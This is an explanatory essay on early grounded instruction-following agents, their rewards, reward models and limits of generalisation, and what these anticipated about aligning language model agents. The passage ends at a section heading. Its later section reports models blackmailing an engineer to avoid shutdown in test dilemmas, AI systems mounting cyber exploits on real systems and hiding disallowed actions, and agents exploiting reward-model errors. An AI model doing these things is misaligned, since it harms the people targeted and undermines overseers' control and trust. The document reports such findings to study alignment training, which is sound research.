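# What early instruction-following agents anticipated about aligning language model agents

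## Agents that followed instructions before large language models

Grounded instruction following means carrying out a verbal instruction by acting in an environment the agent perceives. For example, a person types "put the red block above the blue one", and a program has to work out which blocks these are, reach them, and arrange them correctly. AI researchers have worked on the problem since about 1970. It became an active area of deep learning between 2016 and 2020, when several groups trained neural networks to follow instructions in simulated rooms, on web pages and with robot arms. Most of those agents could do very little outside the environments they were trained in, but building them raised questions that later became central to aligning agents based on large language models. These included where the reward for following an instruction comes from, and what happens when the judge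 of success makes mistakes or the instruction omits much of what matters. Another was how to test whether the agent did what people wanted.

### How an agent learns to put one block above another

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018), one command given to an agent in a small simulated grid meant "put a red circle above a blue square". The environment is the grid, the blocks and the rules for what happens when something moves. The state is the arrangement at any one moment. At each step the agent takes an action, such as moving left or picking up a block. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. An instruction-conditioned policy, π(a | s, c), also takes the instruction c as input, so the same network can behave differently when the user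 asks for blue above red.

One attempt from start to finish is an episode. In the grid of Bahdanau and colleagues an episode lasted 30 steps. The reward is a number that the agent's training tries to make large: say 1 when the red block is above the blue one, and 0 otherwise. If a designer writes code to make that check, it is a programmed reward, and even this tiny piece of code has to take a position on English. Does "above" mean the next square up, or anywhere higher on the grid? Bahdanau and colleagues settled on the next square up, and called the choice arbitrary. (Their main agent, AGILE, learned what the commands meant from examples and never saw the programmed reward.)

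Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formulation, which is to find the policy with the highest expected value of the sum Σ γᵏ rₖ₊₁. Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.91 on the tenth step and about 0.75 on the thirtieth, so training favours reaching rewards sooner. The agent starts by acting more or less at random, without being shown how to move the block, and training raises the probability of the actions that preceded a reward.

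An agent trained by reward must succeed by chance before it can learn from that success. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind put an agent in a virtual room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction that picked out one of them. The agent got +1 for selecting the right object and −1 for the wrong one, and the episode ended when it chose or after 300 steps. The agent learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes. It learned the words only when the researchers also trained it to make other predictions, such as what the next image would be or which instruction words fitted what it was looking at.

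Imitation learning needs no reward. Someone collects demonstrations, here recordings of a person or a planning program moving the red block into place, and trains the network to output the demonstrator's action in each state. The simplest version is behavioural cloning. It spares the agent a long search for its first success, but the demonstrations cover only some of the states the agent can reach. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem on simple web forms in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. They cloned agents from ten demonstrations per task, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Some agents pressed "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes, probably because every demonstration contained that click while the boxes varied. Others ticked and unticked one box repeatedly. When the task required five to twelve ticks,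 the cloned agent's success rate was 0%. An agent that used the demonstrations only to narrow down what to try during trial and error reached 84%.

Many later systems train by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained starting point is called a behavioural prior, a term DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group used for its "Playroom" agents in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020).

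### From SHRDLU to neural networks

SHRDLU is the predecessor that nearly everyone in this field cites. Terry Winograd wrote it at MIT and described it in his doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971). It moved toy blocks on a screen with a simulated arm and discussed them in typed English. When told to pick up a big red block, it first cleared away a green one that was in the way. It learned almost nothing, and Winograd and his collaborators wrote its grammar, word meanings and knowledge of blocks by hand, as programs.

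SHRDLU could also tell the user when a request was unclear. Told to "grasp the pyramid" in a scene with three pyramids, it typed that it didn't understand which one the user meant, and did nothing. Asked how many things were on top of green cubes, it asked the user whether "on top of" meant directly on the surface or anywhere on top. Bahdanau and colleagues faced nearly the same ambiguity in "above" 47 years later, and resolved it by choosing a definition themselves. Winograd intended his program to ask the user. In the preface to his thesis, he imagined computers that ask for more information before they act when instructions aren't clear enough.

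Winograd's program worked only in a very small world. In *Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973), he explained the strategy as "picking a tiny bit of the world to talk about" so that the program could know it deeply. Even there, its coverage was patchy. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), he recalled working through the famous dialogue line by line, without trying to make a program that somebody else could use.

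SHRDLU could learn a new concept if the user defined it in words the program already had. In the thesis dialogue, the user defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU builds one. Hermann and colleagues are therefore slightly unfair when they complain that SHRDLU could not learn new concepts because it needed the syntax and meaning of every word coded in advance. A more damaging limit, which *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) points to, is that the program could not generalise to new environments.

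Semantic parsing, the next main approach, kept the formal representation but had a machine learn to translate instructions into it. A parser turns the block instruction into something like *above(red block, blue block)*, and separate components connect those symbols to a camera and a motor. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024) lists the target languages people have used, including temporal logic, planning languages and ordinary computer code. An engineer can read the formula to see how the parser interpreted the instruction, but somebody has to define the symbols beforehand, and matched pairs of sentences and formulas are scarce.

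*Listen, Attend, and Walk* (2015) marks the turn away from parsers. It trained a neural network to map route directions directly to movements, without a starter dictionary. On the single-sentence version of a standard navigation benchmark, it achieved the best results reported until then, using only about 2,000 training pairs. Two years later, Hermann's agent took both raw pixels and the instruction as input. Such networks have no equivalent of the readable formula that a parser produces between instruction and action, so the designers had to infer from the agent's behaviour what it took "above" to mean.

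### Where the agents of 2016–2020 worked

Grid worlds were the test environments that needed the least computation. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced one with 19 levels of increasing difficulty. Its instructions, such as "put a ball next to the blue door", use a small artificial dialect of English that allows about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible instructions. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of the grid in front of it, and a program called the verifier checks whether its actions have fulfilled the instruction.

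In three-dimensional rooms, agents also had to recognize objects and search for them. In Hermann's world, an agent told to "pick the pink striped ladder" might also find an all-pink ladder and a pink striped chair as decoys. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) used imagery of real buildings instead, with a set of written instructions for navigating them called Room-to-Room.

Household tasks were harder still, because the agent had to change things as well as find them. To build the benchmark *ALFRED*, Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) had a planning program carry out chores in 120 simulated rooms, then paid crowdworkers to watch the videos and write down what a "smart robot" should do. The crowdworkers wrote 25,743 directives, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker, for 8,055 demonstrations of about 50 steps each. A baseline agent trained to imitate the demonstrations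 completed fewer than 5% of the tasks.

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) trained agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Liu and colleagues added harder tasks under the name MiniWoB++, such as forwarding Bob's message to Alice. Of all the early settings, this one looks most like the work people now give to language model agents.

Instruction-following robot arms came last, and most learned by imitation. Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, taught a simulated seven-jointed arm from demonstrations paired with spoken-style descriptions. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020) describes a policy that needed people to label less than 1% of its data with language. The paper also reports that adding a language model already trained on large amounts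 of text let the policy handle many synonyms for which it had no demonstrations.

Most of the work that Luketina and colleagues surveyed in 2019 used artificial language, generated by a program from templates and a small vocabulary. They argued that agents should instead draw on models trained on ordinary text, which might already contain the fact that a key opens doors.

### Language model agents

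A language model agent is a large language model that acts over many steps through tools, code or a computer interface. For the block task, it might read a description of the grid, call a function that moves a block, read the result, and continue until it judges the task complete.

A language model's training runs in roughly the opposite order from that of the early agents. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning on tasks follows, with rewards from, for instance, a program that tests the code the model wrote. Hermann's agent had to learn what "striped" meant and how to walk across a room from the same experience, and its first experiment covered 59 words. A language model has trained on countless sentences containing "above"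 before it takes any action, though it may still be wrong about which sense a user has in mind.

Later research still uses or adapts the old test worlds. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes BabyAI-Text, a version of BabyAI that returns descriptions in words so that a language model can learn in it by trial and error. *AgentSpec* (2026) includes ALFRED among its tests, with seven chores, such as putting a heated apple in the fridge, and a limit of 200 steps.

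### Intent alignment, and what counts as anticipating a problem

An agent is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the user means, rather than what the words or the reward literally specify. Suppose a user asks for the red block to be above the blue one, and the agent pulls the blue block out from the bottom of a tower that the user has spent ten minutes building. The result matches the instruction and earns the programmed reward, but the user is not happy. An intent-aligned agent would try to keep the tower intact, though it might still knock it over through lack of skill. It is a stretch to say that a small network from 2017 was "trying" to do anything, so for the early agents the question is mainly whether training rewarded what the speaker meant.

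In comparing the two periods, a lesson counts as passed on if people or citations link the early work to the later work, as found again if later researchers reached it independently, and as dropped if later practice ignored it. All three are hard to establish. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey, cites papers on parsing commands for robots and on grounding language in tasks. These citations show a link, but they are weak evidence that anyone who builds agents took an idea from those papers. A missing citation is also weak evidence that a lesson was not passed on, since researchers change laboratories and take what they know with them, so a judgment that a lesson was found again will often be provisional.

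Hindsight can make early work seem to anticipate more than it did, so an idea counts as anticipated here only if somebody stated it or measured it at the time. Winograd's clarifying questions meet this test because the preface states the aim and the dialogue shows the program asking them. An example from ALFRED meets it only in part. Shridhar and colleagues point out that an agent told to put a clean apple in the fridge may slice the only apple in the room, which makes the task impossible to complete. They raised this because it interferes with a training method in which an expert shows the learner how to recover from its own mistakes. They did anticipate that irreversible actions make tasks hard to learn, but they did not ask whether an agent should check with someone before cutting the apple, a concern that a reader in 2026 might read into the example.

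A history that included only the worries that lasted would make this period look more far-sighted than it was. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues thought the main obstacle to teaching an agent language with a human in the loop was arguably the amount of data required, since the usual methods then needed hundreds of thousands of demonstrations or millions of reward signals. Pretraining on text has since removed much of that difficulty, at least for learning the language.

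## Training on programmed rewards, and what carried over to new instructions

The agents of 2017 turned an instruction into movement in a few fixed stages. In the DeepMind agent that Hermann and colleagues built, a vision network compressed each 84-by-84-pixel view of the room into 64 seven-by-seven grids of numbers, and a language network turned the instruction into a list of 128 numbers. The agent combined these into one list of 3,264 numbers and passed it to a network with a memory of earlier steps. The last layer gave each possible movement a probability, and the agent sampled a movement from those probabilities.

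The simplest version of the language network added up a vector for each word. That works for "striped ladder", but it gives "the red object next to the green object" the same sum as "the green object next to the red object". For tasks like these, the researchers used a network that reads the words in order.

A separate output of the network predicted the discounted reward still to come, and training compared this prediction with the reward that followed. Suppose the prediction was 0.2 and the agent then picked up the right ladder for a reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, the reward was 0.8 higher than predicted, so training made the preceding actions more probable. After a wrong choice, training made them less probable. Each update moved the network's weights in the direction (R − V(s)) ∇ log π(a | s, c), where R is the discounted reward that followed, V(s) is the prediction, and ∇ log π(a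 | s, c) is the direction that makes action a more probable in state s under instruction c.

Nothing in this formula refers to the meaning of the instruction. The agent learned to associate "ladder" with ladders because a designer's code paid out for ladders when the word appeared. It would have learned to ignore the words if that had paid equally well, and the designers knew this. They scaled rewards, where possible, so that an agent acting at random would average zero, to rule out strategies that did well without reading the instruction. (Other groups soon replaced the programmed reward with one learned from data.)

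### New combinations of familiar words

An agent that follows only the instructions it trained on has arguably memorised a list of commands. To test whether agents could follow new instructions, Hermann and colleagues trained them on about 90% of the possible pairs of a colour and a shape, such as "blue ladder", and tested them on the rest. In each test, both objects in the room matched held-out pairs, so the agent couldn't find the target by ruling out the familiar object. The agents handled the new pairs well, even when they had never received a colour or shape word on its own. They also applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes with almost perfect accuracy. They made more mistakes when applying "lighter" and "darker" to new colours, but still beat chance.

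These results are real, but they make the agents look somewhat more capable than they were. An agent choosing between two objects is right half the time by chance, and the published curves average only the best five of 16 training runs with different settings.

Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017), in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, gave their agent a harder choice. It moved through a map built on the video game Doom, following instructions such as "Go to the short green torch". It had 30 steps to reach the right one of five objects, and received a positive reward for reaching the target and a negative reward for reaching any other object. The researchers wrote 70 instructions, trained the agent on 55, and held out 15 that combined attributes and objects in new ways. The language was very small, and 32 of the 70 instructions were 16 descriptions,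 each written in two word orders, as in "short red pillar" and "red short pillar".

Their main contribution was gated attention, a different way to combine words and image. Each of the vision network's 64 grids can learn to respond to a feature, such as greenness or the shape of a pillar. The language network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each grid, called a gate, and the agent multiplies the grid by it. For an instruction that mentions green, the agent might multiply the "green" grid by 0.9 and the "red" one by 0.1. If it has learned the gates for "green" and "pillar" from separate instructions, it can raise both when it first encounters "green pillar". The designers could also inspect the gates by plotting them, and found that gate 36 rose for instructions about pillars and gate 18 for instructions about armour.

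In the hardest mode, where the agent often had to turn and search before it could see the target, the gated agent succeeded 83% of the time on familiar instructions and 73% on unseen ones. A simpler agent that only joined the two lists end to end scored 24% and 12%. These scores are a poor comparison of how well the two agents generalised, because the simpler one had barely learned its training instructions. Picking one of the five objects at random would succeed about 20% of the time. The medium mode, which kept every object in view, gives a cleaner comparison. There the gated agent fell from 89% on familiar instructions to 75% on new ones, and the simpler agent from 80% to 54%. Both learned from the same rewards and the same 55 instructions, so the network's design affected how far the agent's behaviour carried over.

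Agents trained by imitation did badly in the hard mode, and none scored above 36% even on familiar instructions. Chaplot and colleagues attributed this to the need for exploration. The demonstrations came from a program that read the target's position from the game and headed straight for it, so they were poor examples of how to search.

### What the training cost

Each DeepMind agent trained for up to 640 million time steps, making one decision every four steps. Even then, harder tasks needed a curriculum. To learn to fetch an object from a room with a given floor colour, an agent needed four lessons of increasing difficulty, and only agents that had solved one lesson could solve the next.

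Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues measured the cost more carefully in BabyAI. They counted a level as solved when the agent succeeded at least 99% of the time, then estimated how many demonstrations, or how many episodes of trial and error, it took to get there. These are four of the levels, all set in a single small room:

| What the agent had to do | Demonstrations | Episodes of trial and error |
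|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, among grey boxes | 8,400–12,400 | 15,900–17,400 |
| Go to the red ball, among objects of any colour | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Go to whichever object the instruction names | 149,000–193,000 | 0.9–1.1 million |
| Put one named object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2.2–2.7 million |

The only difference between the second and third rows is whether the agent has to read the instruction. In the second row the target is always the red ball, so the agent can ignore the words. Having to read them roughly tripled the training needed, even though the task is simple.

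A program generated all these demonstrations. At ten seconds each, a person would have needed roughly 700 to 900 hours to teach the last task in the table. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before human teaching was realistic. On the hardest level, which combined every skill, a million demonstrations brought the agent to 77%. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 90.4% with three minor changes to the network. It also made reinforcement learning up to three times more efficient, a modest gain compared with the thousandfold improvement needed.

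### Where generalisation broke down

BabyAI's tests drew instructions from the same distribution as its training. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, a benchmark whose test commands differ from training in one specific way at a time. An agent on a small grid with coloured shapes receives commands such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously", where moving cautiously means looking both ways before every step. The network learns without rewards, from more than 300,000 examples of commands paired with correct action sequences. A test answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence matches.

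The standard network got 97.7% right on new examples of the same kind as those in training. It got none right when the target lay to the south-west, a direction missing from the training routes. It got 35% right when it had to apply "small" to a circle described in training only as "the circle" or "the large circle". After 50 examples of one adverb, it used that adverb correctly in less than 5% of new commands. It got 2% right on sequences longer than the 15 actions allowed in training.

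The network did pass one systematic test. Large objects in gSCAN are heavy and need two pushes to move one grid cell. In 92.5% of cases, the network correctly inferred how to push a heavy object from having pulled one. Its results for yellow squares varied widely between training runs, averaging 55% over three runs with a standard deviation of 39 points. The training data were the same each time, so they can't fully explain what the network did with a new combination.

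These networks failed badly where the DeepMind agents had coped with new word pairs, partly because gSCAN is a stricter test. Choosing the right one of two objects is much easier than producing a dozen actions without an error. The environment may also have mattered. Felix Hill, who had worked on the DeepMind agent, examined this with Andrew Lampinen and others in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalization in a Situated Agent* (2019). They trained agents in a simulated room to carry out instructions that paired known verbs with objects in new ways. Success depended markedly on how many objects and words the agent met in training, whether it saw the world from its own moving point of view, and how much its visual input varied as it acted. Ruis and colleagues cite the paper as showing the benefits of richer environments. A gSCAN network gets much poorer input, a single symbolic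 map of the grid.

A year later, *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the network had also been part of the problem. A general-purpose Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, did well on most of the gSCAN tests and beat more specialised designs when it had attention in both directions between the words and the grid. Many of the remaining errors came from the structure of the commands, regardless of the grid, and the model still needed a surprising amount of data for such a narrow language.

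Varied training helped generalisation a great deal, but architecture also mattered. Gated attention in Doom and the Transformer on gSCAN both got more generalisation out of the same examples. The lesson people often take from this period, that behaviour generalises only as far as training was varied, is therefore too strong even for this period. The experiments support a more limited conclusion, that high scores on familiar instructions gave very little indication of which new instructions an agent would follow.

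### Instructions on web pages

In World of Bits, Shi and colleagues moved the problem to the web because they thought simulated games lacked the open-ended variety of things people make. The agent received an image of the page and the tree of buttons, boxes and text that a browser uses to draw it. The benchmark included MiniWoB, a set of small artificial pages, and tasks that crowdworkers made from real websites by writing a question and recording how they answered it. Because live sites change, the researchers stored the web traffic and replayed it offline, so that every agent was given the same page and the reward stayed well defined.

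Programmed rewards are especially hard to learn from on the web because, as Liu and colleagues point out, one mistake can ruin a whole sequence of actions. If a page offers ten things to click and a task takes five particular clicks in order, an agent clicking at random will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts.

Shi and colleagues trained agents by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The agents got adequate results across a range of tasks, but Shi and colleagues concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". The Decoder quotes this line in *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, an article about the later product, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT agent operates a computer for its user, and a member of its team told an interviewer that the computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

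Agents learned to handle the small artificial pages fairly quickly. *Learning to Navigate the Web*, published in 2019, describes an agent that reached 100% success on several of the difficult ones without any human demonstrations, after training on smaller instructions that the system generated for itself. It coped with forms of up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions, though all of the instructions concerned filling in a form.

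### Learning the words beforehand

Researchers eventually solved the vocabulary problem by having agents learn the words somewhere else first. Hermann and colleagues had already seen this effect on a small scale, when an agent that knew 20 shape words learned 20 new ones faster than an agent that knew two, which in turn learned faster than one starting from nothing. Much of the early training had gone into learning to see and move, but knowing more words also helped. The kind of prior training mattered too. In BabyAI, agents that had first learned to go to a named object in one room needed about half as many demonstrations as untrained agents to do it in a maze, while agents that had first practised in the maze with only one object needed more.

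In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), Hill and three colleagues gave an agent a language encoder from BERT, a model that Google had trained on a large body of ordinary writing. They trained the agent by reward on commands generated from templates, then tested it on instructions that people had phrased in their own words. It did substantially better than chance, although it had not trained on any instructions phrased by people. BERT already represents "sofa" and "couch" as similar, so what the agent learns to do for one word can carry over to the other.

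A language model agent takes this much further, since the same network reads the instruction and chooses the action. After pretraining, such an agent should not need 150,000 demonstrations to learn that instructions name objects. But pretraining has also made generalisation harder to measure. Ruis and colleagues knew exactly which commands they had withheld, whereas few people could say with confidence that a large language model's training text contains nothing similar to a given request, so a situation the model handles well may be less new than it appears.

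### Does good behaviour carry over?

For language model agents, the question has shifted from words to how a model trained to behave well in some situations will act in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started from a test in which models act in fictional ethical dilemmas. Earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter post on the same work.

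Training on examples that resemble the test improved scores on the test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour, much as a gSCAN network could master its training commands and fail on similar ones. Training on data less like the test worked better. In that data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave advice. This training cut the model's own misconduct in the dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

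Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, reports that training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the same responses included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%. Training on three million tokens (pieces of text) of advice helped as much as training on 85 million tokens that imitated the test.

It is hard to imagine an equivalent in the early agents, because someone would have had to teach the Doom agent to avoid the wrong torch by having it comment on other agents' choices of torch. The language model can make this jump from commenting to acting, probably because pretraining has already connected how people reason about a dilemma with how they act in one. These results don't establish that explanation. If it's right, the variety that matters includes everything in pretraining, and a small amount of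 later training can draw on it.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more evidence that alignment training can generalize. AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery of the user. They worked on one failure at a time but on several benchmarks for it at once; Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three for privacy violations. The best methods also reduced the failure on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence of transfer between different tests of the same failure, but it doesn't establish whether training against deception would also make a model more careful with other people's computers.

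The record there is worse. Writing in December for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also listed recent misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail dilemmas.

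Both reports can be true. Kutasov and colleagues found one kind of training that carried over to situations quite unlike those it covered, which the early experiments gave little reason to expect. But the perfect scores came from fictional dilemmas and were a poor guide to what models would do when a cybersecurity task put real systems within reach. The gSCAN network's score of 97.7% was an equally poor guide to how it would handle walking south-west.

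## Learning what an instruction asks for: reward models conditioned on language

The agents in the virtual room and in Doom learned their words because a designer's code rewarded them for reaching the right object. Such code is easy to write for "pick the pink striped ladder", since the program that runs the room already records which object is the ladder. It is harder to write for "build an L-like shape from red blocks", because the L can be anywhere on the grid, in any orientation, with irrelevant blue blocks around it, and the code has to accept all of these arrangements and reject everything else. Bahdanau and colleagues pointed out that a designer who writes such a reward has to write a full interpreter for the language of the instructions. For ordinary English, the designer would have to solve language understanding before training an agent to understand language.

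An alternative to programming the reward is to learn it from examples. A reward model is a network that learns from data, ideally provided by people, to score how well behaviour meets a goal. The reward model in AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples) takes an instruction and a picture of the grid, and estimates the probability that the picture shows the instruction fulfilled. The agent then trains on this estimate.

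### How AGILE learned its reward

AGILE trains a policy and a reward model at the same time. The policy moves blocks around a five-by-five grid, and the reward model D(c, s) outputs a number between 0 and 1 for an instruction c and a state s. The reward model is trained on examples of success and failure. The successes are a fixed dataset of instructions paired with finished arrangements, so whoever supplies them doesn't have to show the moves. For the failures, AGILE stores the states the agent passes through, along with the instruction it had at the time, and labels all of them failures. These labels are nearly always right early in training, because an untrained agent mostly wanders.

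Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss small:

L = average of −log D(c, g) over the finished arrangements g + average of −log(1 − D(c, s)) over the agent's own states s

If the model assigns 0.9 to a finished arrangement from the dataset, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If it assigns 0.9 to one of the agent's own states, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, and training lowers that score. The agent gets a reward of 1 at each step where D is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This threshold turns the reward model into a success detector, which classifies whether the agent has completed the task.

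The scheme adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, an earlier method in which a network learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a learner's. That network takes both states and actions as input. AGILE's reward model takes only states, so it can evaluate what the agent has brought about but not how the agent did it.

Labelling everything the agent does a failure causes problems once the agent starts to succeed, because its successes are labelled failures too. The reward model then gets contradictory labels for the same arrangement, its accuracy drops, and the agent gets worse. To limit this, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the agent's states by their score, discarded the highest-scoring ones, and trained on the remaining fraction, ρ. The best value was 25%. With larger values the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.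 Making ρ too small also does harm, because it discards high-scoring near misses, such as a circle one square too far to the left, which are the most instructive failures.

On the 990 commands about spatial relations, AGILE succeeded 99.5% of the time. The best agent trained on the programmed reward reached 99.9% with an extra training task, predicting rewards. Without that task, it learned more slowly than AGILE. AGILE did just as well on the tenth of the commands that the researchers held out of training.

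Surprisingly, the learned reward taught the agent faster than the correct one, probably because the reward model at first labelled many failures as successes. During the first 20 million steps, the rate of these false positives was 20–50%, depending on ρ. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these errors worked as a curriculum, since the agent was rewarded for rough attempts before the model began to reject them. They became rarer in this grid, and the model's accuracy peaked at 99.5%, but agents in other settings have learned to exploit such errors.

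AGILE needed a lot of examples for such a small language. With 8,000 finished arrangements, it reached about 60%, and the best results took more than 100,000, or over 100 for each command. The researchers also helped the main version with grammar by assembling its network to match the structure of each command. A version that read the command as a plain sequence of symbols still reached 97.5%, so AGILE did not depend on this help to do well.

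The second task was closer to the method's purpose, because nobody wrote a reward function for it. The agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a line, a circle or a "snake". The 36 instructions had about 390 million correct end states in total, and AGILE trained on 100,000 of them. The researchers judged the final states of 200 episodes by eye and found that the agent had made the right shape in 58% of them. It succeeded 92% of the time when the grid held only the four blocks it needed, and 24% when the grid also held four blocks of another colour. In the crowded episodes it tended to build towards the right shape, then got stuck behind the extra blocks, so its main difficulty seems to have been moving around the grid.

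A program generated the finished shapes, so somebody still had to define a "snake" in code. Bahdanau and colleagues proposed having people label pictures instead, but didn't try it.

### Does the goal carry over better than the behaviour?

AGILE's design rests on the intuition that what an instruction asks for should carry over to new situations better than how to do it. To test this, Bahdanau and colleagues trained the agent as usual and then made all the red squares immovable. Almost every instruction about a red square was still possible to carry out, but some of the agent's old solutions no longer worked, and its success on these instructions fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and used its rewards to train the policy further, which raised success to 69.3%.

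That recovers a little over a third of the loss. The test was also easy for the reward model. A circle above a red square looks the same whether or not the square can move, so the model never had to judge anything unfamiliar. The result is evidence that a separate reward model is useful when the physics change, but it provides very little evidence about whether a learned notion of "above" would still work if things looked different.

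A group at Google was working on the same idea at the same time, in a setting where the appearance of things did change. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argued that rewards transfer to new places better than policies do. Their example is an agent in a house told to "go to the fruit bowl". A good reward for this could be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which would work in any house, whereas a policy has to produce a different route in each one.

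They learned the reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. Their version assumes that a demonstrator takes a path τ with probability proportional to exp r(τ), where r(τ) is the path's total reward. Each update compares how often the demonstrator takes an action in a given place with how often an optimal agent for the current reward would take it. The update raises the reward where the demonstrator's count is higher and lowers it where the agent's count is higher. When the two match, the reward explains the demonstrations and the updates stop.

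The dataset had 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated houses, with commands generated from templates. To test each learned reward, the researchers gave it to an exact planner, a program that knew the layout of the house and computed the best possible behaviour for that reward. They compared this with a policy cloned from optimal behaviour. These are the success rates:

| | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
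|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward fitted directly to the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

In new houses, the learned reward succeeded more than four times as often as the cloned policy. But it had an advantage, because the planner using it already had a map of the house, while the cloned policy had to act in an unfamiliar house straight away. The planner made no mistakes of its own, so its failures came from the reward. Between the training tasks and the new houses, the success rate fell by about 30 percentage points for the learned reward and about 32 for the cloned policy, though the learned reward kept a larger share of its original success. AGILE scored low partly because it was trained by trial and error, while the other methods used an exact solver.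 It never learned the tasks that involved carrying objects.

The advantage disappeared when the agent had to learn by ordinary trial and error in the new house, where its success rate with the learned reward was 8.0%. Much of this was a problem of exploration, since even the reward fitted to the true one gave only 9.2%. When Fu and colleagues added hints computed from full knowledge of the house, success rose to 57.5% with the fitted reward but only to 14.9% with the one learned from demonstrations. They attributed this gap to noise. A planner ignores small fluctuations in the reward if there is a large reward at the goal, but a learner that hasn't found the goal yet will pursue them.

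Instructions written by people were harder still. Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, used the Room-to-Room instructions, which average 29 words and were the most realistic language of the three tests. Both of the original reward-learning methods did worse than plain imitation. In buildings outside the training set, a cloned policy succeeded 30.0% of the time, compared with 25.3% for AGILE and 21.6% for a version of Fu's method adapted to learn by trial and error.

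Zhou and Small did better than imitation by giving the reward model more examples. They trained a generator that writes an instruction for any path through a building, and used its output as extra training data for both the reward model and the policy. This raised success in new buildings to 35.7%. Letting the agent practise in those buildings, on instructions the generator had written for the new paths, raised it to 49.1%. The reward model seems to have been the bottleneck, since withholding the generated examples of success from it lowered the score in familiar buildings from 53.0% to 44.4%.

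The intuition behind AGILE is right about goals but only partly right about reward models. "The fruit bowl" means the same thing in every house, but a network trained on examples learns only an approximation of that meaning, which breaks down in new places much as a policy does. A good reward model also helps only if the agent can plan or practise in the new place. Fu and colleagues concede this, and say that a policy may be the better choice where time or safety rules out training on the spot. This applies to a household robot that would break things while learning.

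Robotics researchers have kept working on the idea, mostly in settings where robots can practice. *ReWiND* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from around five demonstrations per task and then teaches a robot variations of those tasks without new demonstrations. *Dream2Reward* (2026) lists several more general-purpose reward models for robots, most of which score how far a task has progressed. A progress score gives the robot something to learn from before its first success. AGILE's reward model may have done the same by accident when it mistakenly gave rewards early in training.

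### From a grid world to an alignment agenda

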